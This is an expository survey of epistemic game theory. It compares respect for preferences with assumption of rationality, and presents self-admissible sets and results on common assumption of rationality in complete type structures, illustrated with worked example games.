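Respect for preferences supports backward induction, which solves a game by working out the last move first. In one of Asheim's games, Ann chooses whether to stop or continue, then Bob does, then Ann does again. Ann's strategies are D (stop at once), FD (continue, then stop) and FF (continue both times). Bob's are d (stop) and f (continue).

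| | d | f |
|---|---|---|
| **D** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **FD** | 1, 3 | 4, 2 |
| **FF** | 1, 3 | 3, 5 |

At her last move, Ann would stop, since stopping gives her 4 and continuing gives her 3. Bob should therefore stop at his move, and Ann should stop at her first. Respect for preferences leads to the same result by similar steps. FD weakly dominates FF, so Bob considers FD infinitely more likely than FF and prefers d. Ann then considers d infinitely more likely than f and chooses D.

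The Dekel–Fudenberg procedure removes only FF. After that, d is better than f against FD but ties with it against D, so neither column strictly dominates the other. If Bob is sure that Ann will stop at once, primary belief lets him think that she would continue twice if she continued at all. Asheim (2022) notes in *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox* that the procedure can miss the backward induction outcome even in games where every player moves only once.

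The main argument for respect is that Ann should expect Bob to be less likely to make a mistake the more it would lower his payoff. Liu (2018), in *Characterizing Permissibility, Proper Rationalizability, and Iterated Admissibility by Incomplete Information*, interprets the ranking as doubt about Bob's payoffs instead of an expectation of mistakes. Bob may choose y or z because his true payoffs differ from those in the table, and Ann considers payoffs more likely the closer they are to those in the table.

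But the condition depends only on the order of Bob's preferences, not their strength. Even if y were worth only a cent more to him than z, Ann would still have to consider y infinitely more likely.

### Assuming rationality

If Ann instead assumes that Bob is rational, she must put his strategies that are optimal for at least one cautious belief before those that are optimal for none. In the spy game, x and z can both be optimal but y cannot, so y comes last and Ann goes to Y.

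Perea's definition requires first that, for every strategy of Bob's that is optimal for some cautious belief, Ann consider possible a cautious type for which it is optimal. She must also consider every pair of a cautious type and a strategy optimal for it infinitely more likely than any pair not of this kind. Without the first requirement, she might consider only types of Bob's that expect Y. She would then have no rational explanation for z and no reason to rank it above y. Requiring assumption in Perea's sense at every level leads to iterated admissibility, which removes y, then X and Z, and finally z, leaving (Y, x).

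This way of ranking strategies favours rational explanations over mistakes. If Ann learned that Bob was not in x, she could explain his being in z by supposing that he had expected her in X and wanted to spy on her, but no belief about her could explain his being in y. If she is confident that Bob is rational, it makes sense to consider rational explanations before giving up that confidence.

### Where the conditions agree and conflict

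Both respect and assumption imply primary belief. If Ann respects Bob's preferences, any strategy that is not optimal for a type comes after a better one, so it cannot be in her primary hypothesis. If she assumes his rationality, every optimal pair comes before every other pair, so her primary hypothesis contains only optimal pairs. Primary belief implies neither respect nor assumption, since it allows Ann to rank the pubs z, y, x.

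Respect and assumption do not imply each other. In the game without spying, assumption requires Ann to put x first but lets her rank y and z either way, whereas respect requires her to put y before z. In Asheim and Dufwenberg's game, Bob's choice depends on whether he considers M or B more likely. Respect requires him to put T before B, because T weakly dominates B, but does not restrict where he puts M. Assumption requires him to put both T and M before B. As a result, proper rationalizability eliminates only B, while iterated admissibility leaves only (T, L).

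Asheim and Perea compare the conditions by listing the possible likelihood orderings and eliminating those that violate each condition. An ordering may put several strategies at the same level, so Ann has 13 possible orderings of Bob's pubs. In the table, the first step covers only Bob's caution and rationality, and later steps add levels of reasoning.

| Condition | Orderings left after one step | Orderings left at the end | Ann's possible strategies |
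|---|---|---|---|
| Primary belief | 7 | the same 7 | X, Y, Z |
| Respect for preferences | 5 | x, then y, then z | Z |
| Assumption of rationality | 3 | x, then z, then y | Y |

Perea uses this game to show that no procedure that only eliminates strategies can compute the properly rationalizable ones. The only strategy such a procedure could remove first is y, and if Bob is left with x and z, Ann's best choice is Y. Removing y would discard the information that Bob prefers y to z, which matters even though he plays neither in the end.

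After one step, the conditions are compatible, because the three orderings that satisfy assumption also satisfy respect. A single step of each is compatible in every finite game, because Ann can put the best strategies of all the types she considers possible first, then their second-best strategies, and so on. The conflict in the spy game comes from the later steps. If Ann is certain that Bob respects her preferences and that he is certain she respects his, every type she considers possible prefers y to z. But assumption requires her to consider a type for which z is optimal.

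In the spy game, proper rationalizability allows Ann only Z, while iterated admissibility allows her only Y. This is a counterexample to Liu's claim that the two concepts are compatible, in the sense that players can always have beliefs that satisfy both. Asheim and Dufwenberg's fully permissible sets for this game are {Y, Z} for Ann and {x} for Bob, so they allow Ann either choice.

Asheim and Perea object to assumption because its ranking of Bob's strategies may not fit the conclusion it leads to. At the end of iterated admissibility, Bob is supposed to expect Y. Against Y he gets 2 from y and 1 from z, yet Ann must still consider z infinitely more likely than y. Her explanation for z relies on Bob expecting X, which he no longer does. Respect avoids this problem because Ann ranks his strategies by the preferences he has once the reasoning is complete.

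The same problem arises in a trading game in Asheim's 1999 paper. There are three equally likely states. If both players agree to trade, they get the payoffs in the table, and otherwise both get nothing.

| | State a | State b | State c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | −9 | 6 | −3 |
| **Bob** | 9 | −6 | 3 |

Ann learns only whether the state is a, and Bob learns only whether it is c. Ann should refuse in state a, where trade can only hurt her. Bob should then refuse when the state is a or b, because Ann would agree only in b, where he loses. Ann should also refuse in b and c, because Bob would agree only in c. Under iterated admissibility, the players therefore never trade.

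But if Bob agrees only in state c, Ann loses nothing by agreeing in state a, whereas she may lose 3 by agreeing when the state is b or c. If Bob respects her preferences, he should therefore consider it more likely that she agrees by mistake in state a, which would let him win 9. This gives him a reason to agree when the state is a or b, which can give Ann a reason to agree when it is b or c. Proper rationalizability therefore allows trade.

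Asheim and Perea find a similar difference in Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 bargaining model. Two players divide a sum of money, and each either commits to a demand or waits. If only one commits, that player gets the amount demanded and the other gets the rest. If both wait, they split the money in fixed shares. If both commit to demands that total more than the sum, they get nothing.

Waiting weakly dominates every demand up to a player's fixed share. Any two of the remaining demands are incompatible, so demanding everything then weakly dominates demanding less. Ellingsen and Miettinen stopped there, with only waiting and demanding everything left for each player. Asheim and Perea point out that a third round removes waiting, because demanding everything is better against a player who waits and no worse against one who demands everything. Both players then demand the whole sum and get nothing.

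Proper rationalizability keeps both strategies. Suppose Ann is sure that Bob will demand everything because he expects her to wait. She gets nothing with either strategy, so her choice depends on what she thinks he might do instead. His second-best option is to demand one unit less, and waiting would then give her that unit. Iterated admissibility requires her to consider Bob more likely to wait than to make this smaller demand, because it eliminates the smaller demand a round earlier.

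The two conditions can still lead to the same prediction, as in the game with D, FD and FF. Asheim and Perea give a sufficient condition for iterated admissibility to keep every properly rationalizable strategy. Roughly, a strategy removed in a later round must be dominated both against all of the opponent's remaining strategies and against only those that dominated other strategies in earlier rounds. In that game, d is better than f against FD alone, and FD is the strategy that dominated FF. Bob therefore needs to know only that Ann prefers FD to FF, and both respect and assumption take that preference into account.

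## Common assumption of rationality and self-admissible sets

Perea's definition of assumption requires Ann to treat certain types of Bob as possible, but the theory that Brandenburger and colleagues published in 2008 does not. They start from any type structure and ask which strategies Ann and Bob can play if both are rational, each assumes that the other is rational, and so on at every level. They proved that these strategies always form what they call a self-admissible set. The iteratively admissible strategies form one such set, but many games have others.

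### Rational pairs

In these type structures, each type has an LCPS over the opponent's (strategy, type) pairs. Ann's (strategy, type) pair is rational if the type's belief has full support and the strategy is lexicographically optimal under that belief. Full support covers Bob's types as well as his strategies, so if he has finitely many types, each of his (strategy, type) pairs must have positive probability at some level. Since such a belief rules out none of Bob's strategies, any strategy in a rational pair is admissible.

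Let R₁ᵃ be the set of Ann's rational pairs and R₁ᵇ the set of Bob's. For each m ≥ 1, Rₘ₊₁ᵃ consists of the pairs in Rₘᵃ whose type assumes Rₘᵇ. Bob's sets have the same definition with the players exchanged. In R₂ᵃ, Ann is rational and assumes that Bob is rational. In R₃ᵃ, she also assumes that Bob both is rational and assumes that she is rational.

Rationality and m-th order assumption of rationality (RmAR) holds if Ann's pair is in Rₘ₊₁ᵃ and Bob's is in Rₘ₊₁ᵇ. Rationality and common assumption of rationality (RCAR) holds if their pairs are in these sets for every m.

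Each step must explicitly keep the requirements of all earlier steps because assumption, unlike probability-1 belief, is not monotonic. Suppose Bob has one pair in R₂ᵇ, one that is only in R₁ᵇ, and one that is irrational. Ann's primary hypothesis gives the first pair probability 1, and her secondary hypothesis gives the other two equal probability. She assumes R₂ᵇ but not R₁ᵇ, because her secondary hypothesis gives R₁ᵇ probability one half. If each step required only that she assume the latest set, she would pass the third step without assuming that Bob is rational.

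### The three conditions

A self-admissible set (SAS) consists of a set Qᵃ of Ann's strategies and a set Qᵇ of Bob's. Every strategy s in Qᵃ must meet three conditions, and every strategy in Qᵇ must meet the same conditions with the players exchanged:

1. s is admissible in the whole game.
2. No mixture of Ann's strategies weakly dominates s when Bob can only choose from Qᵇ.
3. If a mixture of Ann's strategies gives her the same payoff as s against every strategy of Bob's, all the strategies in the mixture belong to Qᵃ.

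The definition resembles that of a best-response set, with weak dominance in place of strict dominance. Neither of the first two conditions implies the other, as Dekel and Siniscalchi illustrate with two small games. In the first game, T always gives Ann 0, while B gives her 0 against L and 1 against R. When Qᵇ is {L}, T satisfies the second condition but not the first. In the second game, T gives her 0 against L and 1 against R, while B gives her 1 against L and 0 against R. When Qᵇ is {L}, T satisfies the first condition but not the second.

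The third condition is necessary because of strategies that are equivalent to mixtures. The following payoffs fit an example from Brandenburger and colleagues.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **N** | 2, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **U** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **M** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

For Ann, U is equivalent to a coin toss between N and D. The set {U} × {L, R} meets the first two conditions, since U is a best reply if Ann thinks the columns are equally likely, and both columns are admissible for Bob and give him the same payoff against U.

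But Ann cannot play U under RCAR. If U is optimal for one of her types, N and D must be optimal for it too, because U's payoff is the average of theirs and can only equal the best available payoff if both of theirs do. M is never rational, since U strictly dominates it. If Bob assumes that Ann is rational, he must therefore take D into account before M. L and R give him the same payoff against N and U, and R is better against D, so he plays R. If Ann assumes that he reasons this way, she expects R and plays D. The third condition excludes {U} × {L, R} because this set contains U without N and D.

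### The characterisation theorem

Brandenburger and colleagues proved that, in any type structure, the strategies Ann and Bob can play under RCAR form a self-admissible set. They also proved the converse, that for every self-admissible set there is a type structure in which RCAR allows exactly the strategies in that set.

To prove the first part, take a strategy s that Ann can play under RCAR and a type t that makes this possible. Let Qᵇ be the set of strategies Bob can play under RCAR. Since s and t form a rational pair, s is admissible, which is the first condition.

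To prove the second condition, we use the fact that t assumes each of R₁ᵇ, R₂ᵇ, and so on. By the conjunction property of assumption, t also assumes their intersection, the event that Bob meets every requirement of RCAR. So there is a level j up to which all of Ann's hypotheses give this event probability 1. Since s is lexicographically optimal under her whole list of hypotheses, it is also optimal under this first part of the list. Mixing the hypotheses up to level j, with small enough positive weights on the later ones, therefore produces a single distribution to which s is a best reply. Together, these hypotheses give positive probability to exactly the strategies in Qᵇ, and so does the mixed distribution. Hence no mixed strategy weakly dominates s against Qᵇ.

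The third condition holds because if s is optimal for t, so is every strategy in a mixture equivalent to s. The other requirements of RCAR concern only the type, so these strategies meet them too. In some type structures, no strategy-type pair satisfies RCAR. The resulting set is then empty, and the empty set counts as self-admissible.

The proof of the second part of the theorem starts with a non-empty self-admissible set. It gives Ann one type for each strategy in Qᵃ, plus one type whose belief lacks full support, and constructs Bob's types in the same way. By the second condition, each s in Qᵃ is a best reply to some distribution ν₁ that gives positive probability to exactly the strategies in Qᵇ. By the first condition, s is also a best reply to some full-support distribution ν₀ over Bob's strategies. The primary hypothesis of Ann's type for s spreads the probabilities in ν₁ over all of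 Bob's rational pairs, and the secondary hypothesis spreads those in ν₀ over all his irrational pairs.

This type assumes that Bob is rational, but strategies outside Qᵃ might also be optimal for it. Brandenburger and colleagues prevent this by choosing ν₀ so that its only best replies are s and the strategies in mixtures equivalent to s. If we picture Ann's strategies as points, this means tilting the line through s until it touches no other strategies. A full-support belief always leaves room for a slight tilt, since small changes keep every probability positive. (Without full support this can fail, as it does for U in the four-row game.)

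By the third condition, all remaining best replies belong to Qᵃ. Ann's rational pairs therefore contain exactly the strategies in Qᵃ, and Bob's exactly those in Qᵇ. Every type in these pairs assumes that the other player is rational, so R₂ᵃ equals R₁ᵃ, and the later steps remove nothing.

### Battle of the sexes with an outside option

In this game, Ann can choose U, which gives both players 2, or try to coordinate with Bob. If they coordinate, she prefers (D, R) and he prefers (M, L).

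| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **M** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

Iterated admissibility first removes M, which U strictly dominates. R then weakly dominates L, because L and R give equal payoffs against U and R gives a higher payoff against D. Once only R is left, Ann prefers D, so the prediction is (D, R).

To find the self-admissible sets, we can leave out M and ignore the third condition, since no strategy here is equivalent to a mixture of others. Both of Bob's columns are admissible, because L is better against M and R is better against D. That leaves three possibilities for Qᵃ:

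- If Qᵃ is {U}, Bob is indifferent between the columns. U is a best reply to L, and also to an equal mixture of L and R, against which D yields 1.5. It is not a best reply to R alone. The self-admissible sets are therefore {U} × {L} and {U} × {L, R}.
- If Qᵃ is {D}, R is Bob's only best reply, and D is Ann's best reply to R. This gives {D} × {R}.
- If Qᵃ is {U, D}, R weakly dominates L, so Qᵇ must be {R}. But U is worse than D against R, so there is no self-admissible set of this kind.

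A type structure with one type for each player supports the first of these sets.

| Type | Primary hypothesis | Secondary hypothesis | Third hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann's a₁** | (L, b₁) | (R, b₁) | none |
| **Bob's b₁** | (U, a₁) | (M, a₁) | (D, a₁) |

Under her primary hypothesis, Ann expects 2 from U, 1 from M and 0 from D, so U is her only rational choice. Bob is indifferent between L and R under his primary hypothesis, but L is better for him under his secondary hypothesis. The only rational pairs are therefore (U, a₁) and (L, b₁). Ann considers (L, b₁) infinitely more likely than (R, b₁), so she assumes that Bob is rational. Bob considers (U, a₁) infinitely more likely than Ann's two irrational pairs, so he assumes that she is rational. The sets R₁, R₂ and so on are therefore all the same, and RCAR holds with the outcome (U, L).

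Common assumption of rationality therefore does not by itself lead to iterated admissibility, even in this simple game. The two predictions have no strategy in common. This could not happen with strict dominance, because every best-response set lies within the set of rationalizable strategies.

Bob considers M more likely than D although M is strictly dominated. Assumption permits this because neither M nor D is rational for a₁, the only type Ann has. Adding respect for preferences would not change the result, because a₁ prefers U to M and M to D, and Bob ranks them in that order. The structure lacks a type of Ann that expects R, which would overturn (U, L). D would be rational for that type, so Bob would have to rank the pair of D and that type before every pair containing M, and he would then play R.

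The other two sets also have simple type structures. For {U} × {L, R}, Bob needs a second type that ranks D before M and therefore plays R. Ann's primary hypothesis gives equal probability to his two rational pairs, and her secondary hypothesis covers his irrational ones. For {D} × {R}, each player needs only one type. Ann's primary hypothesis is R and Bob's is D.

Combining self-admissible sets does not always produce another one. For example, combining {U} × {L} and {D} × {R} gives {U, D} × {L, R}, but L fails the second condition once D is included. A game may therefore have no largest self-admissible set, whereas it always has a largest best-response set. Still, all strategies in a self-admissible set survive the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure, because they are admissible and nothing strictly dominates them against the opponent's strategies in the set. In this game, that procedure removes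 only M.

Every finite game has a non-empty self-admissible set, because the iteratively admissible strategies always form one. This is an advantage over Samuelson's consistent pairs, which some games lack. In his example of such a game, {T} × {L} is the only non-empty self-admissible set. In their supplement, Brandenburger and colleagues add that a consistent pair is self-admissible if all its strategies are admissible. The pair ({T, U}, {L}) in the four-row game is not self-admissible, because U is inadmissible.

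### Types that rule something out

The second part of the theorem relies on the extra type without full support. A pair containing this type is never rational, even if its strategy is optimal for the type. A player can therefore be irrational either by failing to choose an optimal strategy given their belief, or by choosing one but ruling out something the opponent might do or think.

A game suggested by Pierpaolo Battigalli shows why the second kind matters. In Dekel and Siniscalchi's version, Bob always gets 0 from L and 1 from C or R. The table lists only Ann's payoffs.

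| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **M** | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **D** | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Iterated admissibility removes only L, which is strictly dominated. D survives the first round because it is the best reply when, for example, L, C and R have probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. In the second round, D gives the same payoffs as a 50–50 mix of U and M. The surviving strategies form the self-admissible set {U, M, D} × {C, R}.

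Suppose Ann plays D and assumes that Bob is rational. As long as her hypotheses give L no probability, D can be optimal only if C and R are equally likely, and then all three of her strategies yield 2. Her choice of D therefore depends on the first hypothesis that gives L positive probability. If this hypothesis gave R no probability, U would yield 4 and D at most 3, so it must give R positive probability too. Giving L and R probability one half each would work, because D then yields 2.5 and her other strategies yield 2.

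L is irrational for every type of Bob. Because Ann assumes that Bob is rational, her first hypothesis that gives L positive probability must give probability zero to the event that he is rational. The same hypothesis gives R positive probability, so it must include pairs in which Bob plays R irrationally. But R is optimal for him whatever he believes, so he can play it irrationally only if his type lacks full support.

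If all types had full support, D would be impossible under RCAR, even though it is iteratively admissible. Brandenburger and colleagues think that types without full support belong in the analysis anyway. They argue that if Ann considers everything possible, she should consider it possible that Bob does not. They left open which self-admissible sets could arise if every type had full support. Dekel and Siniscalchi point out that the justification for the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure, by contrast, still works if every type's belief about strategies has full support.

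Later work suggests that this need for incautious types comes from the definition of assumption. Catonini and De Vito's cautious belief does not restrict the hypotheses in which Ann allows for Bob's irrationality, so she can include a rational choice of R in the same hypothesis as L, and D needs no unusual explanation. They proved that common cautious belief also leads to self-admissible sets. Each of these sets arises in some finite type structure where every type is cautious, meaning that it rules out none of the opponent's strategies.

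### Type structures as background

A game with several self-admissible sets has several possible predictions under RCAR. Brandenburger and colleagues interpret a particular type structure as the context in which the players meet. The players' earlier experiences may have led them to expect each other to hold only certain beliefs, and the list of types represents what they still consider possible.

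Suppose Ann and Bob come from a community where people in this situation always coordinate on Bob's preferred outcome, so nobody expects R. Ann then chooses U, because trying to coordinate would give her at most 1. If Bob learned that she had not chosen U, he could not explain this by supposing that she expected R. Without the convention, he could use what game theorists call forward induction and reason that she would give up a guaranteed 2 only if she hoped for 3, so she was playing D.

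*Forward induction reasoning revisited* (Battigalli and Friedenberg, 2012) analysed such contexts for games in which players observe earlier moves. In these games, extensive-form best response sets, a counterpart of self-admissible sets, describe what players can do across all type structures. Dekel and Siniscalchi illustrate the effect of context with the outside-option game, again with earlier moves observed. If the only type for which it is rational to decline the outside option is removed, the prediction changes from coordination on the outcome preferred by the player with the option to that player taking the option.

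They also warn that "common assumption of rationality" can be misleading when a type structure leaves out some beliefs. In the structure with a₁ and b₁, Bob assumes that Ann is rational and that she expects L. He does not assume the larger event that she is rational whatever she expects, because he would then have to consider D before M. Restricting the possible beliefs can therefore allow strategies that would otherwise be excluded.

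The same problem can arise from information about caution. Catonini and De Vito describe a type structure for the outside-option game in which common cautious belief in cautious rationality leads to (D, R). Also requiring the players to be commonly certain that everyone is cautious replaces this prediction with (U, L) instead of narrowing it.

For Dekel and Siniscalchi, the right solution depends on what the analyst wants to assume. A given restriction on beliefs leads to a particular self-admissible set. An analyst who will consider any restriction should allow each player every strategy that appears in at least one of these sets. In the outside-option game, that means every strategy except M. An analyst who wants no restriction needs a type structure rich enough to contain all the relevant beliefs.

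Multiplicity is therefore useful to someone who knows the players' history, because it shows how that history can affect play, but it is less useful to someone who knows only the payoffs, since the theorem does not identify which contexts are plausible. A convention may also leave some necessary beliefs undetermined. In the example, it explains why Ann expects L, but Bob chooses L only because he considers M a likelier mistake than D. If b₁ ranked D before M, R would be his only rational choice. Ann, who expects L, would then not assume that he is rational, and RCAR would be impossible in that structure.

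In some games, different self-admissible sets all lead to the same outcome. In *Self-admissible sets*, Brandenburger and Friedenberg (2010) studied several well-known games, including Centipede, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop or continue. The game with strategies D, FD and FF is a three-move version of Centipede. Its non-empty self-admissible sets are {D} × {d} and {D} × {d, f}. Ann stops immediately in both, and they differ only in what Bob would do if he had to move.

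## When every belief is possible: finite orders of reasoning and the limit

In the outside-option game, common assumption of rationality led to (U, L) in a structure where Ann's only type expected L. Since D was irrational for that type, Bob could rank D behind M. Brandenburger and colleagues add a second type of Ann who expects R. The following beliefs fit their example.

| Type | Primary hypothesis | Secondary hypothesis | Third hypothesis |
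|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann's a₁** | (L, b₁) | (R, b₁) | none |
| **Ann's a₂** | (R, b₁) | (L, b₁) | none |
| **Bob's b₁** | (D, a₂) | (U, a₁) | Ann's other four pairs, equally likely |

D is rational for a₂, so Ann's rational pairs are now (U, a₁) and (D, a₂). If Bob assumes that Ann is rational, he must consider both pairs before any pair containing M, so he plays R.

Ann's type a₁ expects L, which is now irrational for Bob, so this type does not assume that he is rational, but type a₂ does. Bob's primary hypothesis contains only (D, a₂), so he also assumes that Ann assumes he is rational, and all later steps hold too. RCAR now leads to (D, R), the prediction of iterated admissibility.

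### Complete type structures

One extra type was enough here because the missing belief was easy to identify. To avoid choosing types game by game, Brandenburger and colleagues use complete type structures. In a complete structure, each player has a type for every full-support LCPS over the opponent's (strategy, type) pairs, and at least one type whose belief lacks full support. Keisler and Lee require a type for every LCPS, with or without full support, but this difference does not affect the results.

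A complete structure needs infinitely many types, since Ann could give L any probability between 0 and 1, and each probability requires a different type. It is not obvious that such a structure exists, because every type added for Bob creates new beliefs that Ann might hold about him. Those beliefs require new types for Ann, which create new beliefs that Bob might hold about her.

Brandenburger and colleagues solve this by using all infinite sequences of natural numbers as the types of both players. A continuous map can send these sequences onto any space in a large class called Polish spaces, by a theorem from descriptive set theory. The possible beliefs about Bob's strategies and types, together with the limits of such beliefs, form a Polish space, so there are enough sequences to label every one of these beliefs.

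### One round of removal for each order of reasoning

In any complete type structure, the strategies that players can choose under RmAR are exactly those that survive m + 1 rounds of iterated admissibility. Rationality alone gives the first round, and each further order of assumption adds one more. In the earlier notation, the strategies that appear in Rₘᵃ and Rₘᵇ are exactly those in Aₘ and Bₘ, respectively.

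The proof is by induction. For the first round, a rational pair always contains an admissible strategy. Conversely, if s is admissible, it is a best reply to some distribution that gives all of Bob's strategies positive probability. We can spread each strategy's probability over a list of types that comes arbitrarily close to every type of his. This gives a full-support belief about strategies and types, and since the structure is complete, Ann has a type with this belief.

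Suppose that the theorem holds up to round m. If a pair (s, t) is in Rₘ₊₁ᵃ, then t assumes Rₘᵇ, in which Bob's strategies are exactly those in Bₘ. By the same argument as for self-admissible sets, nothing weakly dominates s against these strategies, so s survives round m + 1.

For the converse, take a strategy s that survives round m + 1. We need a belief that makes s optimal and assumes each of R₁ᵇ, R₂ᵇ, …, Rₘᵇ, which we build in three steps.

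1. For each i from 0 to m, find a distribution νᵢ that gives positive probability to exactly the strategies in Bᵢ and makes s a best reply among all of Ann's strategies. The definition of iterated admissibility only guarantees that s is best among those in Aᵢ. But if an earlier round removed a strategy r, a mixture of strategies that survived that round does at least as well as r against everything Bob has left. So if r were better than s, some strategy still in the game would be better too.
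2. Put these distributions in reverse order, with νₘ as the primary hypothesis and ν₀ as the last. Since s is a best reply at every level, it is lexicographically optimal.
3. Choose Bob's types so that the levels do not overlap. The primary hypothesis uses only pairs in Rₘᵇ. The level based on νᵢ, for each smaller i, uses pairs that are in Rᵢᵇ but not in Rᵢ₊₁ᵇ. With R₀ᵇ as the set of all his pairs, the last level contains only irrational ones.

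The resulting belief assumes Rₘᵇ at the primary level, Rₘ₋₁ᵇ at the next, and so on, with one level for each order of assumption and a final level for irrationality. Completeness again guarantees a type with this belief.

In the outside-option game, Ann's U and D both survive the first two rounds. The construction gives the following belief to a type of Bob that plays R and passes the third step.

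| Level | Ann's pairs | U | M | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Primary** | Rational, and she assumes Bob is rational | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Secondary** | Rational, but she does not assume Bob is rational | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Third** | Irrational | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

R is better than L at every level. U and D appear at all three levels, but each time with different types of Ann, so no (strategy, type) pair appears at more than one level.

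The third step of the construction requires every strategy in Bᵢ to appear in some pair that is in Rᵢᵇ but not in Rᵢ₊₁ᵇ. For i = 0, the structure must therefore include a type without full support, because pairing any strategy with such a type gives an irrational pair.

For i ≥ 2, Brandenburger and colleagues start with a pair in Rᵢᵇ and put a new hypothesis in front of the type's existing ones. The new hypothesis gives Ann's strategies the same probabilities as the old primary hypothesis, so Bob's strategy stays optimal, but it combines them with types of hers that pass step i − 1 and fail step i. Bob's new type still passes step i, but it doesn't assume that Ann passes step i, so it fails step i + 1. A similar mixture works for i = 1. So in a complete structure, some pairs drop out at every step, even after the set of surviving strategies has stopped shrinking.

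### What finite orders leave out

Iterated admissibility stops after finitely many rounds in a finite game, so some finite order of assumption always yields its prediction. In the game where two players announce numbers from 0 to 100, it takes 50 rounds to reach 51, so 49th-order assumption of rationality is enough. With numbers up to 1,000 and 1,000 to divide, the process would take 500 rounds and require 499th-order assumption.

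Someone analysing a particular finite game therefore loses no predictive power by using finite orders of reasoning, although the order needed may be far beyond what real players could manage. But no single order works for all games. Brandenburger and colleagues had hoped for one condition that would yield iterated admissibility in every finite game, and RCAR was the natural candidate. They also point out that finite orders might not be enough in games with infinitely many strategies.

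### The impossibility theorem

RCAR cannot serve as this uniform condition in many complete structures. A type structure is continuous if types that are close have beliefs that are close. Two beliefs are close if they have the same number of levels and the distributions at each level are close. The complete structure built from sequences of natural numbers is continuous.

A player is indifferent if changing their own strategy never affects their payoff, whatever the opponent does. Brandenburger and colleagues proved that no state of a complete and continuous structure satisfies RCAR unless both players are indifferent. So, except in that trivial case, every state of such a structure fails one of RCAR's conditions at some finite order.

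The reason is that beliefs have too few levels. Under RCAR, Ann must assume each of the events R₁ᵇ, R₂ᵇ, R₃ᵇ and so on. Each event lies inside the one before, so she must assume it at the same level as that event or at an earlier level. She can assume two events at the same level only if they have the same closure.

In a complete and continuous structure, infinitely many of these events have different closures. If neither player is indifferent, all the closures differ, and each event needs its own level. A type with three levels can then assume R₁ᵇ and R₂ᵇ but not R₃ᵇ, because it needs the third level for Bob's irrational pairs. A type with a hundred levels can assume the events up to R₉₉ᵇ. Since every type has finitely many levels, none can assume all the events.

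The closures differ because of continuity. Suppose r is a worse reply than s to one of Bob's strategies, and take a type of Ann that is almost certain of that strategy. Playing r is irrational for this type and, by continuity, for all types close enough to it, so the pair of r and this type lies outside the closure of the set of rational pairs. Bob can have a type that gives such a pair positive probability in its primary hypothesis, and types near that one also fail to assume that Ann is rational. Repeating the argument for each player in turn shows that the closures differ at every order.

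The small structure with a₁, a₂ and b₁ avoids the problem because its sets stop shrinking after two steps, so Bob's three levels are enough.

Allowing infinitely many hypotheses would probably not help. Each smaller event must come earlier in Ann's list, and a list that starts with a primary hypothesis has only finitely many entries before any given entry. Brandenburger and colleagues left open whether the theorem would still hold if beliefs had no first hypothesis, but they consider having an initial hypothesis about a game very basic.

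### Complete structures that allow RCAR

They also left open whether RCAR is possible in a complete structure that is not continuous. Keisler found that it is in a preprint from January 2009, and Lee (2009) found the same independently later that year in *Epistemic Foundations of Iterated Admissibility*. Keisler and Lee combined their results in the 2023 paper, which proves that every finite game has a complete type structure in which some states satisfy RCAR.

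A belief with few levels can assume infinitely many shrinking events. For example, suppose the states are the numbers from 0 to 1. The first event leaves out 1/2, the second leaves out 1/2 and 1/3, the third also leaves out 1/4, and so on. A uniform distribution gives each event probability 1 and gives positive probability to every open set that overlaps one of them, so it assumes all of them at a single level. The events all have the same closure, since each missing point has other points of the event arbitrarily close to it.

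Keisler and Lee build their structure in a similar way. Before giving the types beliefs, they group them by which strategies are to be optimal for them and how many steps they are to pass. Beyond a certain order, the types that fail at the next step form a thin slice surrounded by types that continue, like the missing points in the interval. Each group has as many types as there are real numbers, and so does the set of beliefs that fit the group's description. A standard theorem therefore lets them match types with beliefs one to one. Neighbouring types need not receive similar beliefs, so the structure need not be continuous.

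They also proved that whenever a complete structure allows RCAR, the strategies consistent with it are exactly the iteratively admissible ones. If one of Ann's types satisfies RCAR, it assumes infinitely many events but has only finitely many levels of belief, so it must assume infinitely many of the events at the same level. From some order on, the events therefore all have the same closure as the event that Bob passes every step. Events with the same closure contain the same strategies, because for each of Bob's strategies, the event that he plays it is an open set. By the theorem for finite orders, these are the strategies that survive every round.

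In a complete structure, RCAR either yields iterated admissibility or holds at no state. Unlike in small structures, it cannot yield a different self-admissible set, such as {U} × {L} in the outside-option game.

### Open sets and caution

Keisler and Lee found that two complete structures can generate exactly the same hierarchies of beliefs even though one allows RCAR and the other does not, so the hierarchies cannot explain the difference. This rules out a common interpretation of the impossibility theorem, which was that complete and continuous structures contain too many hierarchies. According to that interpretation, players who rule out no hierarchy know very little about each other, and perhaps they need to know more to reason through every order.

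To show this, they keep the types and their beliefs fixed and change only which sets of types count as open. The definitions of full support and assumption both refer to open sets, so with more open sets, a player has to take more possibilities into account. Keisler and Lee therefore interpret the collection of open sets as the degree of caution needed to assume an event.

In the interval example, suppose we make each of the points 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on an open set by itself. The uniform distribution no longer has full support, since it gives these points probability zero. The events also no longer have the same closure, because no other point is arbitrarily close to a missing point in the new topology. Each event would need its own level, so no finite list of hypotheses could assume them all.

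The same happens in type structures. Any type structure can be made continuous by adding enough open sets, without changing any type's belief. If the original structure is complete and allows RCAR, the new one is complete and continuous, so by the impossibility theorem it does not allow RCAR, even though every type has the same hierarchy of beliefs as before.

Extra caution can only reduce the set of rational pairs, but it does not simply shrink the set of states at every order. A player who assumes the original set of rational pairs may not assume the smaller one, or vice versa. Keisler and Lee show that if two complete structures differ only in their open sets, and their sets of pairs differ at some order, then at every later order neither set contains the other.

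For most other conditions in epistemic game theory, the choice of open sets is a technical matter. For example, rationality and common belief in rationality gives the same result under any choice that preserves the measurable sets, which are the sets to which beliefs assign probabilities. Lee had already argued in the 2009 paper that the economic meaning of "nearby" types needed more scrutiny, since adding open sets can make any type structure continuous. Keisler and Lee conclude that modelers should treat the open sets as a basic part of the model, alongside the beliefs, and not as a description of which types are similar.

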